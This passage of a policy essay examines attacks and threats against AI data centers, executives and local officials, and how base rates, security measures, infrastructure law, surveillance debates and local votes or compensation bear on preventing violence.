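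Even strong risk factors do not make the test useful. If losing a job made someone ten times as likely to attack, their chance of attacking would rise only from one in 10 million to one in a million.

Intelligence agencies have met this problem on a large scale. Veilleux-Lepage describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for terrorist couriers. He reports an error rate of 0.008 percent and about 15,000 people wrongly flagged. Those figures don't match, because 0.008 percent of 55 million is 4,400. A total of 15,000 would fit a population of about 190 million, roughly Pakistan's at the time. On either figure, the program would have wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists despite its tiny error rate.

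To estimate how often a test will wrongly flag harmless people, researchers need to know how common its warning signs are among them. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the public about characteristics that researchers had recorded in 125 lone-actor terrorists. It also tried the unmatched count technique, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. The technique is meant to make embarrassing answers easier to give, but direct questions worked better in this survey.

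Threat assessment avoids much of the base-rate problem by starting with people who have already alarmed someone. *Beyond binary* describes it as identifying, assessing and disrupting one person's movement towards violence, using tested risk factors and professional judgment. The Dutch police and Britain's Channel programme work this way. The article also reports a consensus that a general terrorist profile would be "impractical, infeasible, and unethical".

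A test is much more useful when applied to a smaller group in which attackers are more common. If relatives, colleagues and police officers reported 2,000 people for making threats or trying to get weapons, and five of the 10 future attackers were among them, the same test would flag four or five attackers and about two harmless people. A more realistic test that caught 70 percent of attackers and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others would flag about 400 people, including three or four attackers. Police could interview that many people, but the test result would not be grounds for arresting them.

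Existing tools for assessing a person's risk of violent extremism may be inaccurate, and *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* notes that researchers have not validated most of them. Overestimating a person's risk can lead to surveillance, stigma and a longer sentence, while underestimating it can lead to releasing them too soon.

### From property to people

The Yorkshire croppers are the clearest case of one group moving from breaking machines to murder. Under Veilleux-Lepage's substitution effect, they would have killed William Horsfall because guards had made the remaining mills harder to attack. McCauley and Moskalenko, who list revenge among the personal routes to violence, would stress the deaths of two Luddites at Rawfolds. The croppers had both reasons, so the case does not show which explanation is correct.

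By Veilleux-Lepage's account, extremists in the British animal rights movement also moved from destroying property to sending letter bombs, and their campaigns drove some researchers out of their field. Other groups, such as the Vulkangruppe and the Earth Liberation Front, did not go on to attack people. Kaczynski targeted people from the start, and reports about the man accused of attacking Altman's home mention no earlier sabotage. These cases suggest that sabotaging property is not simply an early stage of violence against people.

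*Risk of What and Why?* analysed the files of about 500 people whom the authorities had assessed as a possible terrorism concern. It found 10 clusters of risk factors, some tied to particular kinds of behaviour. One cluster, which combined anger, threats and a mixed criminal record, resembled the profile of ordinary violent offenders. Assessors therefore have to specify which act they are concerned about before they can estimate its likelihood.

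Lone assassins may be a better guide than arsonists to what predicts attacks on people. *Characteristics of Lone-Wolf Violent Offenders*, by McCauley, Moskalenko and Van Son, uses US government reports to compare assassins with school attackers. Despite their difference in age, the two groups had four things in common: a grievance, depression, a recent personal crisis, and experience with weapons outside the military. None of these is specific to technology, so a crisis may make a person dangerous while current public controversies determine whom they attack. That would make the chief executive of an AI company a likelier target in 2026 than in 2016.

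Isolation can also make a group more violent. Della Porta found that clandestine cells cut off from their sympathizers justified more extreme violence, and came to care more about protecting and avenging their members than about the original cause. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild followed much the same course after other extremists disowned it.

What attackers write about people is probably a better warning of violence than the number of fires they set, so Europol's remark about individuals as targets deserves more attention than the decline in attacks it reported.

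### What violence does to a movement's support

Polls differ on how many people approve of political violence. Veilleux-Lepage cites an Emerson College poll taken about a week after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, in which 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. *Political Violence Webinar Slides 2026* (2026), from the polling organization PRRI, covers attitudes toward five hostile acts, including killing a political opponent and damaging property. Depending on the act, 41 to 62 percent of people under 30 completely rejected it, compared with 58 to 84 percent of those aged 65 and over. These figures leave out people who "mostly" rejected an act, so counting everyone else as a supporter would overstate support for violence.

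Support for violence in surveys depends heavily on the question's wording and the target. In polling described by PolitiFact, more than 27 percent of Democrats said violence was justified to remove President Trump from office, and 22 percent of Republicans said it was justified to keep trans women out of girls' sports. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes an Ohio State University survey that used AI to ask follow-up questions. Far fewer people endorsed violence than in standard polls, one of which had put the figure at 24 percent.

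Polls that exaggerate support for political violence could encourage it. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), McCauley and Moskalenko argue that beliefs about public opinion can encourage or discourage political violence. Someone who wrongly thinks that a quarter of the country is on his side may find it easier to act. Lubrano reports that after the Altman attack, some online commenters wished for one every night. Their comments may have had the same effect on readers who took them for the general view.

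An attack can also change opinions about the cause. The most extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its radical flank, may discredit the moderates or make them look reasonable by comparison. The data center dispute offers a rough test, because polls were taken before and after the worst American attacks, which came in April 2026. A large majority of Americans opposed local data centers in March, and a majority still opposed building more in October. Opposition did not collapse, but the two polls asked different questions, and rising electricity bills could have offset any support the movement lost because of the attacks.

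Violence has sometimes led to concessions, such as higher farm wages in 1830 and a short-lived standard rate for weavers in 1826. But the Berlin power cut of January 2026 had no visible effect on data centers.

Much of the harm from violence and threats falls on lawful opponents. A neighbourhood group in Indianapolis had to distance itself from the shooting, and peaceful residents of Emporia lost a way to be heard when officials dropped public comment because of threats.

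## Protecting data centers, offices and people

Police can rarely identify attackers in advance, so most protection has to go to the places and people they might attack. Data center owners already had mature security, but had designed it mainly to keep intruders away from the computers.

### Where the attacks landed

Kleyman (2026), writing for the data center association AFCOM, lists the traditional parts of a data center's physical security: guards, fences, cameras, badges, entry logs, locked cages around equipment, and mantraps (small lobbies with two doors that never open at the same time). Many operators considered physical security important but not always strategic. The recent attacks and threats were mostly aimed at other targets.

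| Where | Cases | Who normally provides protection |
|---|---|---|
| Building sites | Meudon 2025; Amsterdam 2026 (alleged damage) | Developer and builders |
| Power supply | Tesla's Grünheide factory 2024; Adlershof 2025; Berlin 2026 | Grid company |
| Offices | OpenAI (alleged) and Mila, both 2026 | Employer or landlord |
| Homes | Ron Gibson and Sam Altman, both 2026 | Police, and employers for some executives |
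| Local officials at work | Saline Township, Salix and Emporia, all 2026 | Town or county |

No outsider reached the computers in a working data center in any of these cases. The closest to an exception is the fire in Kathmandu, which demonstrators started during wider unrest unrelated to AI.

Fences and badges at data centers may still be worth the money, since they may be the reason attackers go elsewhere. Badges and logs also help guard against employees. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as common as breaches by outsiders. Those surveys probably include theft and spying, so the ratio is a poor guide to sabotage. In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), Veilleux-Lepage discusses disillusioned AI researchers as a possible threat, but says there is no documented case of one committing or planning violence.

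### Deterrence, detection and delay

Lighting, visible guards and a real chance of arrest will deter a bored vandal, but they have less effect on someone who expects to be caught. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was allegedly carrying a document with his own name on it.

Barriers delay intruders, but spending on stronger ones is wasted unless somebody is watching and somebody can come. If an alarm sounds as soon as an intruder starts on a barrier, and help takes eight minutes to arrive, the barrier has to hold for at least eight minutes. If nobody notices the intruder until he is through, it makes no difference how long the barrier held.

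These measures suit a compact site with one owner. They are far harder to apply to a power network that spans a region, where limiting the effects of an attack is more realistic.

### Spare capacity and quick repair

Engineers use N for the amount of equipment a site needs to run. If a building needs four cooling units, N is four. With one spare (N+1) it has five, and with a complete duplicate set (2N) it has eight.

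A duplicate helps most when the same event cannot disable both copies. Suppose a site has two power supplies, each out of action 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for this share of the year:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about 53 minutes a year

Now suppose that one failure in ten disables both:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or nearly nine hours a year

The second supply still helps, but the site is without power about ten times as long. Deliberate attacks are more likely than ordinary faults to affect both supplies, because attackers choose them for their effect. The American Security Project therefore recommends spreading important systems across several data centers, some of them hundreds of miles apart.

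Repair matters as much as prevention, because the hours of service lost equal the number of failures multiplied by the average repair time. The attacks on British phone masts in 2020 put each affected base station out of action for an average of 45 days. If every repair had taken 11 days, as at Kirkby, the network would have lost about three quarters fewer hours of service from the same number of attacks. Utilities can shorten repairs by keeping spare parts and trained crews, and by agreeing to lend them to each other.

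Spare capacity and quick repair limit disruption no matter who caused the damage, even if the police never learn why. By preventing an attack from interrupting service, they can also frustrate someone who hopes to bring down civilization. They are useful even if nobody attacks, because natural hazards can also damage data centers. American Security Project cites an estimate that 79 percent of the 97 data center markets tracked by one analytics firm face serious risk from flooding, extreme wind, wildfire or other hazards.

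The main obstacle to keeping a duplicate site idle is cost, because demand for AI computing exceeds supply and the company gives up revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practise switching between sites. It also warns that even a slight disruption can have long-term consequences for training AI models. That seems too pessimistic for short outages, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. The warning is more plausible for a long outage when no other computers are free.

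### Why companies cannot do it alone

Some owners are building their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government. This may protect a data center, but it does nothing for neighbours who rely on the public grid, as the Berlin residents and hospital patients who lost power in January 2026 did.

Companies also lack the powers of a state. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a CSIS essay written after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf that March, points out that companies have strong security operations but no armies or air defences. To a lesser extent, the same limit applies to arson, since a company can guard its own site but cannot investigate a crime or patrol public land.

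The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defences, equal to 0.4 percent of the additional $500 billion it needs for AI computing. If the estimate is roughly right, cost is not the reason for weak protection.

Its other main remedy is to build more data centers, with faster permits, so that some can take over when others fail. This makes engineering sense, but every new site also brings another rezoning vote and more neighbours, who would have less time to object if permits were faster. The plan could therefore put more councillors in Gibson's position.

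### Standards and American rules

Data center owners mostly follow voluntary standards, which customers write into contracts. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, includes controls on who may enter secure areas. The European series EN 50600 divides a data center into protection classes, with stricter access controls for more sensitive areas. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, rates sites from Tier I to Tier IV by how well they keep running through maintenance and equipment failures. These standards suit the buildings they cover, but they cannot bind utilities or protect employees at home.

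American law adds little protection for private data centers. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 assigns a federal agency to each of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Data centers are not a sector of their own, and the American Security Project complains that no single agency leads the response when someone attacks one. Federal systems in commercial clouds must meet physical security requirements, but most infrastructure operators are private companies that those requirements don't cover. Bloomberg Government found in April 2026 that data center owners, many of them large technology companies, largely decide how to secure their sites.

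Government help was also patchy. The FBI had increased its contact with owners, but the federal cyber agency CISA had gone largely silent during a partial government shutdown, and had stopped studying how a data center failure might spread to sectors such as healthcare. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already criticized the lack of any separate security effort for AI data centers. In November 2026, Rajic's *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* still urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings.

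The electricity grid has stricter rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage system, adopted a physical security standard called CIP-014 after an attack on a Californian substation in 2013. Owners of transmission equipment must identify the stations whose loss could make the grid unstable or cause failures to spread. They must then assess the threats to each of those stations and write a security plan. Outside reviewers check both the choice of stations and the plans. The standard is meant to prevent regional blackouts, not to keep any one customer supplied.

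The American Security Project wants Congress to make AI data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with minimum standards for physical and cyber security. This would at least settle who is in charge of protecting them, but the proposal does not address how the designation could affect protesters. Since 2017, many US states have raised the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure, often after protests against pipelines. If those laws came to cover data centers, a peaceful protester who sat down at a gate could face a much more serious charge. Lawmakers who want the designation should exclude nonviolent trespass from the higher penalties.

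### British, European and German law

The British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. It promised a team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the security agencies, and coordination with the emergency services during an incident. The status brings more help than obligations, but a bill introduced in November 2025 would give larger data centres legal duties on cyber security and incident reporting. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government described Britain as still weighing such rules.

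The European Union's two main laws on protecting critical infrastructure date from December 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires governments to identify the organizations that provide essential services, and requires those organizations to assess their risks, protect their sites and report serious incidents. Data centers fall mainly under the second law, NIS2, which covers computer networks but also requires companies to protect the physical surroundings of their systems.

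Germany put the resilience directive into law with the KRITIS umbrella act ("KRITIS" is short for critical infrastructure), which the Bundestag passed on 29 January 2026. The directive required Germany to pass such a law, and the government had already sent the bill to the upper house in October 2025, as the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (2025) shows. Arsonists cut off power in Berlin less than four weeks before the Bundestag vote, and the attack may have hurried it.

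The act took effect on 17 March and covers ten sectors, including energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare, according to *KRITIS Umbrella Act now in effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026). Operators must guard against natural disasters, technical failures, human error and attacks. Companies can be fined for violations, and their managers are personally liable, according to *Das neue KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

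PwC's *KRITIS-DachG passiert den Bundestag* (2026) explains that operators have three months to register once they know that the act applies to them, then nine months to complete a first risk analysis, which they must repeat at least every four years. An operator that used all the time allowed would finish its first analysis in March 2027 at the earliest, more than a year after the Berlin attack. It is too soon to say whether the act has improved security.

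Germany's critical infrastructure law generally applies to facilities that supply at least 500,000 people. The January power cut in Berlin affected about 100,000. Berlin's grid qualifies because it serves several million people, but the local utility of a town of 100,000 would fall below the threshold even if the whole town could lose power. The government still has to decide which facilities count. CMS's *KRITIS Ordinance* describes a draft that covers companies in information technology, among other sectors.

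The first section of the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) calls for a national strategy that considers how much critical infrastructure operators should have to disclose. Publishing the detailed layout of a power network could help an attacker, but residents near a planned data center mostly want to know who is building it, how much water and electricity it will use, and who will pay. An operator can answer these questions without publishing a cable map, so security is a poor reason for the secrecy that angered people in Claremore and Emporia.

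### Executives, staff and councillors

Spare capacity can't make up for the loss of a person, so protecting people depends on early warning and on making them harder to reach. Large companies can afford to do this for their leaders. In 2023 Meta raised its yearly allowance for the security of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his family to $14 million. The same sum would give $28,000 to each of the 500 or so American towns that had restricted data centers by August 2026.

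Nobody has shown that Veilleux-Lepage's substitution effect, a shift of attacks to less protected people, has happened with AI. Criminologists who study ordinary crime usually find that protecting one target displaces only some offences, and sometimes protects nearby targets too. Still, a company that hires bodyguards for its chief executive could give other staff some protection at little cost, such as a place to report threats and someone trained to assess them. Lubrano recommends threat assessment and better security for staff as well as leaders. OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 covered all its San Francisco staff and depended on someone passing on a warning.

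Councillors have no corporate security department. After a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman at her home in June 2025, several states took legislators' home addresses off official websites. Towns could do the same for councillors, though voters have a fair interest in knowing that a councillor lives in the district. An election office could confirm this without publishing the address.

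Meetings are harder to protect. Emporia's online meetings reduced the risk to officials but also silenced people who had threatened nobody. Meeting in person with officers in the room, as the council in Salix did, takes more police time but still lets residents speak.

In *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, Goldenberg (2026) argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need to be included in security planning and to get industry support to plan, train and prepare for emergencies. A rural sheriff can hardly be expected to prepare for a fire at a vast computing campus on a normal budget. But officers have arrested opponents of data centers at public meetings, and industry money could make them look like the developer's private guards. A public written agreement that limits the money to emergency training would reduce this problem.

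### Figures from people who sell security

The danger appears to be growing fast. The American Security Project cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals called physical security a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. In another survey, by AFCOM, more than half of data center professionals named human threats as the biggest risk. An executive at Salute, which sells security and other services to data center operators, told Bloomberg Government that he had seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries.

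All of these measure concern. An inquiry to a security firm shows that a customer is worried, and in April 2026 customers had just read about drone strikes in the Gulf and shots at a councilman's house. Vendors also have an interest in describing the problem as broadly as possible. *Data Center Security* (2026), from the risk consultancy Kroll, describes connected risks that include cyberattacks, insiders, workplace violence and targeted threats. The advice may be sensible, but Kroll could sell more consulting to clients who accept the whole list.

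Counts of actual incidents would be better evidence than vendors' claims. But the American Security Project notes that American data centers have no general obligation to report physical intrusions, so these rarely become known. A confidential reporting scheme would help owners learn from each other and let outsiders check the vendors' claims.

### The dispute over "anti-tech extremism"

In 2026 journalists obtained several American police and intelligence documents warning of "anti-tech extremism". According to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, the documents circulated among the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, regional offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. One assessment, from New York City, predicted that rapid advances in AI over the next five years could contribute to violent extremism and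 to "large-scale protests", which are a constitutional right.

The Philadelphia bulletin blurred this line further. Sledge and Biddle report that its signs of a growing threat included small acts of vandalism, online calls for boycotts, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Only the vandalism is illegal. A police spokesman replied that the center respects lawful protest and that its assessments provide "situational awareness" without treating protected speech as criminal. That fairly describes a bulletin's purpose, and no arrests have been reported as a result of this one. But officers who read that complaints about bills are a warning sign may well view people who complain with more suspicion.

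Early intelligence work seems justified. Veilleux-Lepage expects most future attackers to belong to no organization and to show few of the signs that counterterrorism agencies usually look for. The Counter Extremism Project says that police, data center operators, utilities and contractors may each hold only one piece of the information, so a threat could go unnoticed unless they share it. It advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the means to act and steps towards an attack, rather than opposition to AI alone.

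That advice is sound because a warning sign is useful only if attackers show it more often than other people do. If seven in ten attackers complain about electricity bills, and so do seven in ten of their neighbours, complaining doesn't help the police identify attackers. Watching a particular person's home while trying to get a weapon is a much more useful sign, because hardly anyone else does it.

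Lubrano, Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage warn that treating critics as suspects could make violence more likely. Extremists who say that technology serves a surveillance state would have new evidence to show recruits, and moderate opponents might conclude that lawful protest only gets them a police file. Abrams wants intelligence agencies to concentrate on signs of violent intent and to apply the law equally across party lines. Lubrano criticizes the Trump administration's counterterrorism strategy for prioritizing far-left terrorism when people of many political views, or none, attack technology.

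Veilleux-Lepage advises practitioners to track the grievance itself, including talk of lost jobs and of who is accountable for AI. This advice is in tension with his warning, because millions of peaceful people talk that way. The two are compatible if analysts track such talk only in aggregate, as the Soufan Center did when it counted hostile posts, and open a file on a named person only because of something that person has done or threatened.

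It is uncertain how much surveillance radicalizes people. The best evidence is Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements and della Porta's work on clandestine groups, but both concern harsh policing more than quiet monitoring. No one has tested whether monitoring radicalizes opponents of data centers. But attackers are so rare that monitoring has little benefit, and even a small backlash would outweigh it.

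In 2010 Pennsylvania Governor Ed Rendell apologized because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking. Both left and right have objected to the present monitoring. Sledge and Biddle did so in The Intercept, and The Blaze, a conservative outlet, complained that the authorities had arrested, removed and monitored people for ordinary political speech.

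Police also need campaigners' help. If someone in a campaign against a data center starts talking about shooting a councillor, the other campaigners will probably hear it first, and they are less likely to report it if they think the police are already keeping files on them.

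## How AI is introduced in public, and what may reduce attacks

Guards and spare power supplies limit the damage after someone has decided to attack. How a company or government introduces AI may affect how many people decide to. Three policies have serious defenders: giving communities a real say, helping the people who lose out, and deploying the technology while enforcing the law firmly. A government can combine them, but they rest on different ideas of why people turn to violence.

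### A real say, including the power to refuse

Supporters of local control think the main danger is leaving residents with no official way to influence a project. Someone who can vote against a project has less reason to attack it, and people who lose a fair vote may accept the result more readily than people who never had one. On this view, a hearing is not enough if the project will go ahead whatever residents say, because they gain nothing by attending and the hearing may only make them angrier.

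Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a policy memo for local officials, argues that developers count on getting approval before a town can assess the risks. It recommends that towns demand transparency and apply rigorous standards. The memo is campaign literature and barely covers what a town might gain from a data center.

In June 2026 fourteen states were considering temporary bans on data centers, which Abrams thought might relieve some of the pressure behind the attacks. She also cites surveys in which 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Nearly all of the people who lack this trust are peaceful, so the surveys are better evidence of a widespread grievance than of a cause of violence. More direct evidence comes from Dieter Rucht, who found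 that governments that negotiated early avoided the worst clashes over nuclear power, though he compared only a few countries.

Giving towns the power to refuse projects can harm people who live elsewhere. If every town turns down a power line that a whole region needs, nobody gets it. Refusals can also push a project towards places less able to resist. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, reports that more of the new American data centers are going to rural areas.

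### Jobs, income or a share of the gains

Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth drew a different lesson from the Swing riots. In a post on the LSE business blog, they suggest that modern societies think about welfare and alternative employment "instead of constraining the pace of technology adoption". They were responding to proposals such as that of Bill de Blasio, who promised as a presidential candidate to create a federal commission that could refuse firms permission to automate. They argue that new technology drives growth, so slowing it leaves everyone poorer, while supporting the people who lose out removes much of the reason to riot.

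Their evidence is that threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could find other work. This compares places rather than testing the effect of providing jobs. A modern experiment comes closer to such a test. In *Summer Jobs Reduce Violence Among Disadvantaged Youth* (2014), Sara Heller followed 1,634 students from high-violence schools in Chicago, some of whom won places in a summer jobs programme by lottery. Over 16 months, the winners had 43 percent fewer arrests for violent crime than the others. The jobs programme is very probably the reason, because the winners were chosen at random. However, teenage street violence is very different from firebombing an executive's house, so the result may not carry over.

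Cushioning also has to suit the grievance. A retraining grant might help a taxi driver who has lost fares to Waymo, but it would not help someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction or who dislikes the cars' cameras. The form of the help matters too. Farm labourers in 1830 already had poor relief, and one of their demands was that farmers and parishes stop mixing it with wages.

### Deploy and enforce the law

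The case for firm enforcement is that a new technology often benefits millions of people a little and bothers a few neighbours a lot. Only the neighbours come to the public meetings, so local decisions will be too cautious. Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If Waymo is right that its cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, a city that keeps them out will have more injured pedestrians.

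Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state legislatures, which have often overridden towns that block new housing, are unlikely to do the same for data centers because the public dislikes them so much. It says federal action is more promising because politicians in Washington worry about losing the AI race to China. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a precedent for limiting local zoning powers. Towns kept a say over where phone masts went, but they could no longer refuse one because of its radio emissions if those met federal limits. Many lawsuits over masts followed, but there was no known wave of attacks on them in the next two decades.

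Enforcement can be firm without harsh sentences. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence. Parliament relied on severe punishment in 1812, when it threatened frame-breakers with hanging although hardly anyone would testify against them. Against robotaxi attacks, enforcement could begin with companies reporting every attack and pressing charges. Without charges, as in Sherman Watson's case, police may be unable to seek the recording.

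But overriding local decisions takes away a peaceful means of opposition that people were using. Officials can also insult opponents, as when President Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities rejecting data centers would "end up being backwards and poor".

### Do concessions reward violence?

The main objection to the first two policies is that they can encourage more attacks. If a council drops plans for a data center after a shooting, other angry residents may conclude that shooting works, and peaceful campaigners will look naive. This fear is reasonable, because farmers' wage concessions in 1830 may have encouraged riots nearby.

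Research on terrorism gives some support to both sides. In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found that Israelis who lived near terrorist attacks became more willing to make territorial concessions, although very high levels of violence had the opposite effect. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups with 42 policy goals and found that they had achieved only three of those goals, or 7 percent. Both papers studied organized groups fighting states, so neither result transfers easily to a zoning dispute. Together they suggest that attacks can change public opinion without achieving most of the attackers' goals.

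The best reply to the objection is that timing matters. A council that changes a project after a petition, before any violence, rewards petitioning. The change also gives lawful campaigners an example to show people considering violence who say that nobody listens.

After an attack, officials can keep to the timetable and evidence they already had. In Indianapolis, that would have meant holding the council's vote as planned and deciding it as if nobody had shot at Ron Gibson's door. Refusing any concession after violence, as some would, still lets the attacker decide, because one gunman could defeat a reform that thousands of peaceful people had nearly won.

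### Ballots, moratoria and permits in 2026

American opponents of data centers have often used lawful channels. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local data center measures, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

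The ballot measures gave voters very different amounts of power. *Data centers on more than 3 dozen local ballots* (Lawrence, 2026) counts 17 measures that would prohibit data centers and eight that would let local governments permit them. Some Ohio towns banned all data centers, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Several votes in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory, so officials may ignore them. One community in Wisconsin now requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million, which gives them something close to a permanent veto over such projects.

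*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters opposed the data centers and that more than half of the ballot measures began as citizens' initiatives. Campaigners are most likely to collect enough signatures where opposition is strongest, so the share of voters opposed is probably higher than it would be nationwide. A Pew survey of 10,548 adults, described in *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (Gibbs, 2026), is a better guide to national opinion. It found that 60 percent would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, including 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners.

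By August 2026, local governments had passed more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centers, according to a Heatmap count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. The center notes that moratoria have different aims, and it thinks more transparency, consultation and conservation could settle some of the concerns before a town resorts to one. Councils can also compromise on the length of a pause. Memphis's council split 6 to 6 on an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one by 7 to 5 (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

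These bans have stopped surprisingly little. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed projects at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts that the industry expects to bring online in 2027:

2.3 ÷ 38 ≈ 6 percent

Some bans are purely preventive, such as the moratorium on "mega data centers" that Boise, Idaho, passed in November when it had no applications for one. Opposition seems to achieve more by wearing a developer down than by changing the law. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a review of public records that found 25 projects cancelled after local pushback in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. The limits of bans matter for the argument about closed channels, because a town may win one and then learn that the building is going up just outside its boundary.

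State governments have been slower. The New York legislature passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul chose to act on her own (Hughes 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her executive order of 14 July suspends state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. She also plans a framework to give localities money from new development, according to *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a copy of her press release on WebWire.

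Politicians in other states have hesitated to follow, Aton (2026) reported in August in *Coming to a county near you*. State and local governments can also come into conflict. San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, and a state senator promptly promised a legal challenge, according to Hallas (2026) in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*.

Residents have much less to vote on with robotaxis. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. Cities can only comment or object. State control makes sense, since a car that crosses five cities in an afternoon can hardly follow five sets of rules. In a letter about the traffic jams of 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called for more "operational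 transparency" towards local agencies, Barmann reports. Waymo replied that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully. Two days before Lurie's letter, Uber had written to the city blaming Waymo for much of the congestion. Uber competes with Waymo for riders, so regulators would do better to ask for the cars' records than to rely on either company.

### Have open channels meant fewer threats?

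Nobody seems to have measured whether open channels, such as local votes, reduce threats. The threats that Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 came while local restrictions were spreading, but that is poor evidence that open channels do no good. Towns with a fierce dispute are more likely to hold a vote and also more likely to have someone who sends threats, so the two would appear together even if voting calmed people down. The death threat in Marshall, Michigan, shows only that a concession does not prevent every threat.

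A fair test would compare similar towns with and without a vote. Researchers could use towns where a petition narrowly qualified for the ballot and towns where it fell a few signatures short, and count the threats that officials reported over the next year. If officials in 10 percent of such towns would normally receive a threat, and a vote halved this to 5 percent, researchers would need about 430 towns with a vote and 430 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 41 measures of November 2026 are far too few. A study of all the local restrictions could be large enough, but towns don't record threats in the same way.

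### Evidence from waste sites and wind farms

Researchers have studied procedure and compensation much more closely in disputes over where to put waste sites and wind turbines, but almost all of this work measures whether people accept a facility, not whether they attack it.

Offering people money to accept an unwanted site nearby can reduce their support for it. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8 percent said they would accept the site. The researchers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 across interviews, and support fell to 24.6 percent. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the drop by saying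 that many villagers had seen accepting the waste as a civic duty, and the payment turned it into a deal they didn't like. These were survey answers, but the village was facing a real decision.

Fair procedure has a better record, though the evidence is mostly correlational. For *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects* (2018), Jeremy Firestone and colleagues surveyed 1,705 people living within eight kilometres of American wind turbines. Even after allowing for how the turbines looked and sounded, residents viewed the project more positively if they thought the developer had been open and the community could influence the outcome. The cause may run the other way, since people who like the turbines may remember the planning process more favourably.

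Howard Kunreuther and colleagues similarly found that developers in 29 disputes over waste facilities in the United States and Canada succeeded most often where residents thought the facility met a need and was well designed (*Siting Noxious Facilities*, 1993). Public participation and trust in the developer also helped.

South Korea's search for a nuclear waste site is the most useful comparison because it led to violence. In 2003 the head of Buan county volunteered the county as a site without the county council's approval. Months of clashes between residents and police injured hundreds of people, and protesters beat the county head. In an unofficial vote in February 2004, about 92 percent of voters rejected the site. The government then promised 300 billion won (roughly $300 million) to the host community and required a local referendum before choosing a site. Four places competed in 2005,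 and Gyeongju won with 89.5 percent in favour.

Compensation and a binding vote came together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The government had also removed the most dangerous waste, spent reactor fuel, from the plan, and Gyeongju already had a nuclear power station. Still, the vote very likely made some difference, since Buan had been offered money as well. Swiss villagers balked at a payment in a survey, while Korean voters accepted one in a referendum, which suggests people may judge money differently when they can turn it down.

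### Choices for robotaxis and other visible AI

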